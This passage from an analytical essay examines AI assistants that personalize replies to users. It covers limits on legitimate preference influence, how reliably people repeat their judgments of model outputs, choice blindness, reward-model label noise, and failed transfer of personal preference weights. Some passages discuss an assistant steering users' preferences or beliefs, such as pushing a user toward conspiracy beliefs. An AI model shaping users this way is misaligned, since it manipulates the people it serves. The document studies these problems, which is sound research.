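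The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring that people approve of a nudge both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues say their ParetoUD condition generalizes this idea. ParetoUD would stop an assistant from making Bob a believer, but it would also stop it from nudging Diana. Others appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking calmly, but nobody can observe a user in that state, so a developer would have to guess.

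The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a true preference underneath inconsistent ones. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* defends his claim that much behavioral economics relies on an "inner rational agent" with no basis in psychology. Sugden argues instead that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their choices are consistent. He also gives opportunity priority over welfare and over particular parts of well-being, such as health. Applied to an assistant, this view would shift attention from whether the user's profile is right to what the user can easily get. A user who reads warm replies 98% of the time loses little if they can get a brisk one with one click, but rather more if they have to argue with the assistant for it.

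This avoids having to rank March against September, but an assistant still has to write a first reply, and the opportunity criterion doesn't determine what it should be. Users often keep the default, as Mary did. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on self-determination theory, calls the criterion a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology. Part of the worry about influence is that a person could keep every option but lose the inclination to use any of them.

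### Judgments as evidence and as authority

Some of this dispute is about what a user's choice is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgments. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely followed this model and tended to turn down annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Under the evidence model, a judgment gives the developer a reason to believe something, for example that a claim is false or that a community would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, a judgment is itself a reason to act, because of who made it.

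Coyne writes about annotators, who judge responses meant for other people. A single annotator has no authority over those people, although a randomly chosen, representative group might. A user choosing a reply for themselves has a more obvious claim to authority.

The previous sections' discussion of noise and standard errors treats choices as evidence of the user's weights. On this view, a developer can discount a choice that looks careless or out of date, or that the assistant induced. If the choice instead has authority, a user who picks the warm draft has decided the matter, even if they picked a brisk one in March. Authority can still have conditions, since people don't usually think that consent obtained by deception is binding. But to discount a choice on those grounds, the developer has to show that the influence was improper, not just that it happened.

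Coyne recommends using different models for different qualities. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence from people who know, and a user's preference for a comforting answer has no authority over it. Deciding whether a language model should take a stand on political controversies requires representative public input. Coyne would leave tone mostly to developers, arguing that there is no correct tone and that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, though annotators may supply evidence about what customers like. This is less convincing for personalized replies, because the user reading them surely has a stake in their tone.

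Coyne also warns about companies that claim to defer to other people's judgments while keeping control of the process, so that others seem responsible. A company that says it only gives users what they prefer would be doing something similar if its product had shaped those preferences.

### Limiting influence without forbidding it

The most common objection to this suspicion of influence is that good teachers and advisers change people's preferences too. A student who learns to enjoy proofs has a preference they wouldn't otherwise have had, and few would call that bad teaching. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the whole point of a tutor or therapy chatbot.

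Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from this view in *Constructive Alignment*. They hold that preferences have several layers, from immediate wants to lasting values, and that they change over time and are partly constructed through interaction. Since some influence is unavoidable, they propose that a system should improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it changes the user. Their model tracks the user's beliefs and preferences separately. It also separates what the assistant does from how designers present it, because a menu or a default can shape preferences too.

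They propose five limits. The assistant shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, or leave them regretting how things went. It shouldn't change their preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. To measure how much a policy $\pi$ changes someone, they compare it with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

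$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between preference states, $T$ is the end of the period and $B$ is the total influence allowed. In the warmth example, with the unsteered model as the baseline, the gap reaches about 0.48 by the twentieth reply. A second limit caps $\Delta_\theta(t)$ at every moment. Kanwal and Tran call this a limit on speed, but as written it caps the size of the gap, however slowly the gap grew.

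The limit on false beliefs can distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores were identical. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas Diana can get up and exercise without believing anything untrue. The limit on regret wouldn't help, because Kanwal and Tran measure regret from the user's state at the end, when Bob has been influenced and is delighted. This limit has the same weakness as final reward, so it must be combined with the others.

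To separate the two cases this way, somebody has to decide which beliefs are false, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is thin. Their example of a good correction comes from their earlier research, in which students' preferences about how to learn rested on mistaken folk theories and changed when the students learned that the theories were wrong. Tastes in warmth or brevity seldom rest on a factual mistake, so a style profile would have to rely mainly on the cap on total change.

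That cap depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor instead of no tutoring. An assistant that made a student love proofs as much as a good tutor would have would then use none of the influence the cap allows. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when somebody's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. So a developer who can choose the baseline can justify a great deal of influence, and much of the argument about legitimate influence becomes an argument about which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with the size of $B$ and how to measure $\theta$.

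Pettigrew suggested asking whether people approve of a change both before and after it happens, which works well for some teaching. Adults who sign up for a course usually want it to change them and are usually glad afterward. The test works less well for children who hate practicing the piano. Either way, comparing the assistant to a teacher seems a fairly weak defense of its influence on style. People hire a tutor partly to change what they appreciate, but few start using an email assistant hoping it will change their taste in emails.

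## Do people repeat their own judgments of model outputs?

All four views accept that people contradict themselves, but they disagree about why. A simpler question is how often people change their choice when they see the same prompt and the same two responses again. That rate limits how well any profile can predict their choices.

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which examined whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it knows about them. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history, then compared pairs of responses to questions they had actually asked. The same model wrote both responses, one with nine stored facts about the participant and one without. Participants answered on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In the three-day retest mentioned earlier, ten participants repeated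 75 of these comparisons.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But the samples are so small that a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the strength of the first answer made no difference.

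### Why 68% agreement implies a ceiling of 80%

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Suppose that whenever a user sees pair $i$, they pick the response they favor with probability $m_i$, which is at least 0.5, and that their earlier answers have no effect on later ones. The chance $a_i$ that two answers agree is then

$$a_i = m_i^2 + (1-m_i)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (2m_i - 1)^2 = 2a_i - 1$$

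Average agreement of 0.68 means that $(2m_i-1)^2$ averages 0.36. An average can't exceed the square root of the average of the squares, so $2m_i - 1$ averages at most 0.6 and $m_i$ averages at most 0.8. A system's best strategy is to guess the favored response every time, which is right with probability $m_i$. It can therefore predict at most 80% of single choices, however much information it has about the user's lasting preferences.

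When users repeat 68% of their judgments, the best possible accuracy reaches 80% only if every comparison is equally clear. If users always repeat themselves on 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, agreement is still 68%, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%.

This makes some results look better than they would against a target of 100%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of choices in a test limited to strong preferences, which is about two thirds of the way from chance to the 85% ceiling for such preferences. The ceiling doesn't transfer directly to other datasets, but people may have reversed some of the PRISM choices that EXACT failed to predict if asked again.

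However, the ceiling is quite uncertain. If the 75 comparisons are independent, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 57% to 77%, which corresponds to ceilings from 68% to 87%. The true range is probably wider because only ten people made all the comparisons.

The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. All 75 first answers favored one response over the other, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time. The study seems to count that answer as a failure to agree. If half of the 24 failures were ties, people who picked a side both times picked the same one 81% of the time, and the ceiling for those choices would be about 89%.

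If participants' repeated answers are not independent, the estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. Participants who remembered their first answers would agree with themselves more than if they had chosen independently, so the real ceiling would be lower. But if choices depend on something that varies from day to day, such as whether the user is in a hurry, a system with that information could exceed the ceiling.

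### Judgments that people repeat well

People can repeat some judgments of model outputs quite reliably. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. Each later saw three of the pairs again, with the responses in the opposite order. Their ratings of overall similarity matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases, where guessing would match about one time in five, and differed by one point in the other eight.

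Different annotators agreed with each other much less, scoring 0.37 for overall similarity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator seems to have had a fairly steady idea of what makes two responses alike, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the differences between them. But they repeated their ratings within a single session, and judging similarity doesn't require deciding what one wants. Comparing these results with the three-day retest therefore can't show whether preferences are harder to repeat than similarity judgments or whether three days gives judgments more time to change.

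High reliability in a large dataset doesn't show that individuals repeat their own judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their responses, then split the judgments into random halves. The halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the interface labeled the advertisements and 0.966 when it didn't.

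Such figures can occur even when individuals are very unreliable. If single judgments of the same items correlate at only 0.1, averages of 300 judgments will correlate at about 0.97, because the individual variation cancels out. This helps a developer who trains one model for everybody, but it doesn't show that a profile based on 20 choices from one person is reliable.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

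Few developers plan for repeats when they collect preference data, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM. They paired near-duplicate items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

This isn't quite a retest result, because more than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved different responses, which a person may have good reasons to score differently. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but only 65 also had practically identical responses, and the same model wrote both responses in only 44 of those 65.

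Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. Their appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same prompt-similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. This larger set probably includes many different responses to the same prompt, and the median seems to come from it. If so, neither the 56.4% nor the 54.9% measures how often people contradict themselves about the same text.

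The 44 exact repeats are more informative. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, and one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These percentages don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. An annotator who scored the same reply 80 and then 82 would not be included. If the dataset contained 400 exact repeats, 25 non-attitudes would be about 6% of them.

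The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective, value-laden or creative requests. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as support for their categories, but they coded the inconsistencies by judging whether the content gave people a plausible reason to have a preference, so a strong link between content and category was likely from the start.

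Another, more ordinary explanation for some of the 44 is that identical text can deserve different scores at different points in a live conversation. For example, "You're welcome!" is pleasant after a useful exchange but irritating after a useless one.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test whether wording affects judgments. In it, 100 annotators rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset has no exact repeats, but the researchers found three pairs they considered equivalent.

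| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across all three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these large differences as signs of constructed preferences, but some pairs support that interpretation better than others. For the security question, more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings substantially, yet the averages barely changed because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, as they would with random error. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, which random error wouldn't normally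 cause.

Even the reactor result may have arisen because some annotators read the second prompt as an engineering question. The first prompt is about ignoring alarms, whereas the second is a request for a plan to maximize power output, with suppressing shutdown mechanisms mentioned only at the end. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Without exact repeats, it's also impossible to tell how many of the large differences would have appeared with identical wording.

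In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured each person's consistency by dividing the variation in their ratings of prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, by the variation in their ratings of random sets of prompts. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio, then repeatedly drew panels of five from each half and from the whole group. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11.

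But this measure of inconsistency never compares two answers to the same question. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious invasions of privacy will give widely varying ratings within that theme, and may look inconsistent. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter, and prompts near the cutoff of 50 will tend to flip. The result shows that choosing annotators this way changes the verdicts, but not that the removed annotators had no stable views.

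Developers can't easily avoid the problem by screening people in advance, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain them.

### Swapped choices that people don't notice

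Experiments on choice blindness pose a further challenge, because they show that people can fail to notice when someone has switched their choice. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and did not mention 87% of the switches at the time.

Wu (2026) tried the same thing with AI responses in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses. After some choices, a new page showed only the response they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

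One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate and cited its claim about brightness in the sky.

The swap took place after these people had made their choices, so the experiment tested whether they remembered which text they had picked. Someone could favor the same response nine times out of ten and still fail to notice the swap, especially after reading 20 pairs of unfamiliar answers with no label to help. Failing to notice it therefore doesn't show that they had no preference.

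The explanations also show that at least some people retained their reasons without realizing that the text had changed. In 69 of the 182 undetected swaps, the person's explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. One participant praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. Another 42 explanations matched the swapped response, and 71 were too vague to match either.

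Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Nine never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. A paid participant might reasonably assume that the website had made a mistake and carry on.

Showing participants the same pairs again later, without a swap, would better test whether they had preferences. Participants with no preference would repeat their original choices about half the time. If those who missed the swap repeated theirs 80% of the time, they must have had preferences. Wu leaves retesting to future work.

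The experiment gives developers a reason to be cautious about users' explanations. In 21% of all swaps, people gave reasons for liking a response they had just rejected, and those reasons could easily end up in a written profile. Wu also cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a swapped face favored it in later choices. If the same happens with writing styles, an assistant that wrongly tells a user "you prefer warm replies" could make the statement partly true.

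### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu also tested how much unreliable choices damage reward models. Wu trained a smaller and a larger model on 160,800 comparisons of AI responses, after reversing the preference labels on between 10% and 50% of them. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

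Wu presents this as hidden damage, since a developer who checks only accuracy would miss it. But some of the fall is what a good model should do. If people favor one response with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of labels are reversed at random, the labels will favor it with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, the result is 0.68. The fitted difference in reward falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75. The model still gives the correct response the higher reward, but with less confidence because the labels are less informative. In personalized decoding, where the size of the reward determines the strength of steering, the assistant would steer in the right direction but more gently.

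When 50% of the labels are reversed at random, they carry no information. The smaller model's accuracy fell to chance, and using the model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking one at random. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

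The errors did more harm when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. People probably do make more errors on close comparisons, but Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which teaches the model the opposite rule for those pairs. In the three-day retest, agreement on slight preferences is consistent with people picking the response they favor about 71% of the time, so real errors should do much less damage than this test suggests.

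The 91% from the swapping experiment isn't an error rate for labels either. Ordinary annotation software records a person's choice before anyone could swap it, so failing to notice a later swap doesn't make the recorded choice wrong.

Robustness with 160,800 comparisons also gives limited reassurance about a profile built from 20, because errors are much less likely to cancel out. A user who picks their preferred response 80% of the time will pick the other one in four of 20 choices on average. About one in five such users will do so six or more times.

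### Ratings, comparisons and the wording of the question

Much of the evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms concerns scores, whereas most personalization methods use comparisons. A large change in a score doesn't always mean a change in preference, because someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still pick the same response from each pair.

People use rating scales in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Rankings based on comparisons correlated more strongly with the group's consensus (0.78 to 0.92) than rankings based on ratings did (0.71 to 0.87). This measures agreement between people rather than self-consistency, but it suggests that comparisons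 remove at least one source of variation.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses and separately asked which of two responses was better. The results differed between the two formats for 59% of 500 comparisons. Only 14.2% of the comparisons were full reversals, like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles. In another 45%, one format showed a preference and the other a tie. Ties are common with ratings because two decent responses can easily both get a 6.

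When neither the rating nor the comparison was a tie, they favored the same output 66% of the time. Different people seem to have done the rating and the comparing, so some of the disagreement is probably between people. Even among comparisons, one annotator's answer matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only the annotator or only the majority called it a tie.

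The reasons for the disagreement are also unclear. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while people who rated them marked it down for its density. Their abstract describes the opposite pattern in another case. People may well attend to different qualities when comparing than when rating, but these examples don't show which qualities matter in general.

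The feedback format still had practical consequences. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with a reference response, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 points for the comparison model and 5.0 for the ratings model. The way users give feedback could therefore change which personalization method a developer judges to be better.

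Individual scores and direct comparisons agree more when researchers pool many people's answers and the options clearly differ. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), the argument with the higher individual score won 75% of direct comparisons, and 84% when the scores differed by more than 0.5.

Changing the question can affect the answer even if the format stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. Everyone first learned how many points each event was worth, so the researchers could treat the goal as fixed. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

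The question about immediate outcomes shifted people slightly but significantly toward routes that had collected more points so far. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers designed a question to direct attention to where a route led, but it moved answers significantly toward good decision-making instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, and comparing routes is quite different from comparing prose, so this is modest evidence that wording matters and that its effects are hard to predict.

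Displaying extra information had a clearer effect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put a calculated score next to each route, people's choices matched that score more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. Displaying a word count beside each draft might similarly make users appear to value brevity more.

### Practice, mood and fatigue

People who judge many items may also change their judgments because they get better at judging. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Everyone labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

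In a second round of labeling, people kept about 65% of their original labels on average. Self-agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with experts at 0.51 and non-experts at 0.39. Some of the changes seem to reflect learning rather than chance. People often replaced a broad label like "liking" with a more specific one, and they became faster and more certain. Language models also did slightly better at the same task when given the later labels as examples.

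This fits Plott's idea that practice makes choices more accurate, but recognizing flattery is a skill, and it's less clear what it would mean to get better at knowing how warm you like an email to be. The annotators also attended a session that clarified the task after the first round, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. If a user's first and fiftieth comparisons disagree, a developer can't tell from that alone which one to trust.

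In the same study, the average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 51 to 61, and people felt more frustrated and less satisfied with their performance. Fatigue may have affected their consistency, but Markiewicz and colleagues didn't test whether the most tired annotators were the least consistent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise suspect that fatigue explains why one of their training methods failed when people moved to a new game. Participants in that group did report more trouble focusing, but they had also learned a harder rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of difficulty.

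None of these studies manipulated mood or tiredness and measured its effect on preferences between responses, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency either one causes. A retest would be an inefficient way to find out. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is 1.2 when tired and 0.2 when rested, and two responses differ by one point of brevity. The user would repeat their choice 57% of the time if their state stayed the same and 53% of the time if it changed. Detecting that gap reliably would take more than 850 repeats in each condition.

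It would be much easier to compare how often the user picks the shorter response in each state. The same user would pick it 77% of the time when tired and 55% when rested. With about 36 comparisons in each state, that gap would be twice its standard error. A developer could collect these comparisons by asking people similar questions at random times of day and recording how tired they felt. Randomly assigning people to answer before or after a demanding task would give stronger evidence, because people who report being tired may also be busy or using their phones.

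## Does a user's profile carry over to new prompts and topics?

A user's profile may fail on new prompts even if the user always makes the same choice between the same two responses. Personalized decoding needs weights that predict choices the user hasn't made yet. The direct test is to fit a user's weights on some prompts, then check whether they predict that user's choices on other prompts better than weights fitted to all users. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test in late 2026 and found that the personal weights predicted no better than the shared ones.

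### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, learns a few attributes from many people's choices, as LoRe does, but it splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an existing reward model's 4,096-number representation of a prompt and response together, and $V$ combines those numbers into 1 to 20 attributes. The shared weights $\bar{w}$ describe what people prefer overall, and $\delta_u$ describes how user $u$ differs from that. Weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe, so one user can dislike an attribute that another likes.

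Suppose the shared weights are 0.3 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth, and one user's personal part, $\delta_u$, adds 0.4 to brevity. If one response is a point briefer and a point colder than another, it scores lower under the shared weights (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2) but higher under the user's full weights (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). Personal weights raise accuracy only if most of the predictions they change become correct. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero for everyone leaves a single reward model, and comparing it with the personalized model shows what personalization contributes.

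Most of the results come from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 comparisons each, and held back a fifth of the conversation turns for the final test. Other turns of the same conversation could presumably stay in the training data, so this test should be easier than predicting choices on a new topic.

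On the unseen turns, the full model picked the preferred response about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the reward model it started from. All of the improvement came from the shared weights. The personal weights changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs (0.19 points). Users with at least 200 comparisons gained nothing from them, and neither did the 37 with at least 250. Removing the penalty that keeps personal weights small made no difference. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a randomly chosen stranger's weights predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own.

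Eldagla and colleagues also tested the procedure a developer would use for new users. They learned the attributes and shared weights from 140 people, then fitted only the personal part for each of 60 others.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights only | Shared and personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

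The losses were small. They slightly exceeded the variation between runs at 10 and 50 comparisons, but not at 5 and 25. A developer who asked these users for 10 comparisons would have done at least as well by ignoring the answers.

### The error in LoRe's code

This result conflicts with the high accuracy LoRe seemed to achieve, and much of the conflict comes from the formatting error mentioned earlier. LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the model saw rejected responses wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could get almost every comparison right by preferring the response without brackets. This worked for any user on any prompt, including prompts held back for testing.

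The corrected accuracy of about 59% is no better than that of the reward model without personalization. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's authors supports their view that the formatting error caused the discrepancy. They also fixed a second error in the code, which was supposed to keep the learned attributes close to the direction that the original reward model uses for scoring but instead loaded an unrelated column of numbers from inside the model.

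It's hard to say how much of each published LoRe figure is due to the error. LoRe's paper reported 71% for new PRISM participants, for example, not 98%. But until somebody reruns those experiments, they are poor evidence that profiles carry over. PReF's test with 28 volunteers avoids this problem because it used a different method and people judged the new responses directly.

Even with the format corrected, LoRe did worse on Community Alignment than the reward model it started from. It predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the unseen ones, so it had mostly memorized individual choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of the training comparisons and 67% of the unseen ones.

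### What could explain the missing personal effect

There are at least four possible explanations. Users may not differ in any stable way. They may differ, but in ways that depend on the context. The 4,096-number embedding may not capture what users disagree about. Or there may be too little data to estimate real differences.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences by planting known ones in control experiments. In one control, 60 artificial users, who each liked some qualities of a response and disliked others, judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. For 37% of the pairs, one user preferred the first response and another preferred the second. A single set of shared weights predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. In another control, the researchers used real PRISM responses but altered the embeddings so that one group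 of users favored a certain direction and another group opposed it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per user.

The controls show that the method would have detected strong preferences that apply to every prompt, even in a small dataset. They are much weaker evidence that it would detect weak preferences. The weakest signal planted in PRISM was half as large as the typical total difference between two responses. If that total were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the difference along any one direction would typically be a 64th of it, so the planted signal would be about 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less even, but real differences in taste are surely subtler than the planted signal. The 60 artificial users also never made mistakes, whereas the ten people in the three-day retest failed to repeat about a third of their choices.

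Weak personal preferences would barely affect accuracy even if a developer knew them exactly. Suppose shared weights predict 67% of choices, and personal taste accounts for a tenth of the variation in how much a user prefers one response to another. If reward differences are roughly normally distributed, adding the user's true weights would change the prediction for only about one pair in ten, mostly close calls, and raise accuracy by about one percentage point. If personal taste accounted for a quarter of the variation, the gain would be about three points. Weights estimated from noisy choices would capture only part of either gain. The null result therefore makes large differences between users that hold across contexts unlikely on these data, but personal taste that accounts for 5% or 10% of the variation could easily have gone undetected.

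Too little data is therefore a reasonable explanation only if the preferences are weak. The users with over 250 comparisons make this explanation less likely, though there were only 37 of them.

The controls don't test context-dependent preferences, because every planted preference applied to all prompts alike. The user described earlier has a weight of +1 on brevity for code and −1 for personal advice. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, a single personal weight would come out near zero, and the user would look like everyone else. The embedding represents the prompt along with the response, so one of the learned attributes could stand for "short answers to coding questions", but nobody checked whether the method would find one. Planting a preference that reverses between topics would be a simple addition to the existing controls.

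The controls can't rule out a deficient embedding either, since both planted preferences along directions that the embedding already contained. This explanation is quite plausible because the embedding came from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, and such training does little to preserve the details on which people disagree. The work on reward features described earlier supports this explanation, since it found that individual weights helped only when the features came from training that distinguished between raters.

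A developer could test for length preferences without using the embedding. In Community Alignment, word count predicted people's choices only 50.8% of the time, so on average they hardly cared about length. But some users could reliably prefer long responses and others short ones, and these preferences would cancel out in the average. To check, the developer could count how often each user chose the longer response in half of their conversations and see whether this predicts their choices in the other half. If it did, users would have consistent length preferences that the embedding misses.

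### Shared preferences also failed to transfer

The shared weights carried over well to other users. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two groups and fitted the weights separately for each. One group's weights correctly predicted 67.0% of the other group's choices, compared with 67.2% for that group's own weights.

Shared weights learned on PRISM carried over badly to Community Alignment. In a separate fit, they predicted only 59.8% of unseen choices in Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for shared weights learned on that dataset. They also did worse than the reward model that both sets of weights started from, which predicted 63.6%.

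People's preferences seem to have depended more on the dataset than on the person. The two datasets differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the responses and in the instructions people received, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. But it suggests that a profile could fail on a new kind of task even if the user still differed from the average in exactly the same way, because the average may change with the task.

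### How much of a person appears on every occasion

Psychologists approach the same question by dividing up variation. Latent state-trait theory treats a measurement as the sum of a trait, which stays with the person, a state, which belongs to the occasion, and error. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the trait's share of the total variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var(trait)}}{\text{Var(trait)} + \text{Var(state)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

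If people's lasting levels of anxiety have a variance of 1, and each person's scores vary around their own level with a variance of 3, the ICC is 0.25. The other 75% of the variance could come from the occasion, from error or from any mix of the two.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied this to Chameleon, a dataset of three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, all in different communities. For every post, GPT-4o answered personality, values, motivation and risk questionnaires as if it were the author, which gave scores on 26 dimensions. It answered them once using counts of emotional and social words and once using patterns that a language model had identified in the text. The average ICC was 0.26 with the first method and 0.28 with the second. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72% to 74% of the variance in expressed psychology comes from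 the occasion.

The figure includes both the effect of the occasion and measurement error, as the paper's formula shows. The two can't be separated because the data contain only one post per person in each community. Separating them would require at least two posts by the same person in the same community at about the same time.

The error is probably large. When both methods scored the same trait in the same posts, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If the two were equally good measures of one trait, about 94% of the variance in each set of scores would come from factors they did not share.

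Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods agree on the overall shape of each profile, with an average correlation of 0.71 across the 26 dimensions. But profiles from unrelated posts might agree almost as well, because nearly everyone scores higher on benevolence than on gambling. Comparing one method's profile of a post with the other method's profile of a randomly chosen post would show how much of the 0.71 is specific to the author.

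A further problem is that three posts per person can create the appearance of a trait. Suppose the scores were pure noise with variance 1. Each person's average over three posts would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1/3. An analysis that treats all of this as differences between people would report an ICC of

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 0.25$$

which is close to what Harry and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their figure for differences between people is inflated, but describe it as an upper bound that makes their conclusion conservative. They also argue that noise would not have produced such similar ICCs for 26 different dimensions. With 1,667 people, however, noise would put nearly all of them between about 0.23 and 0.27.

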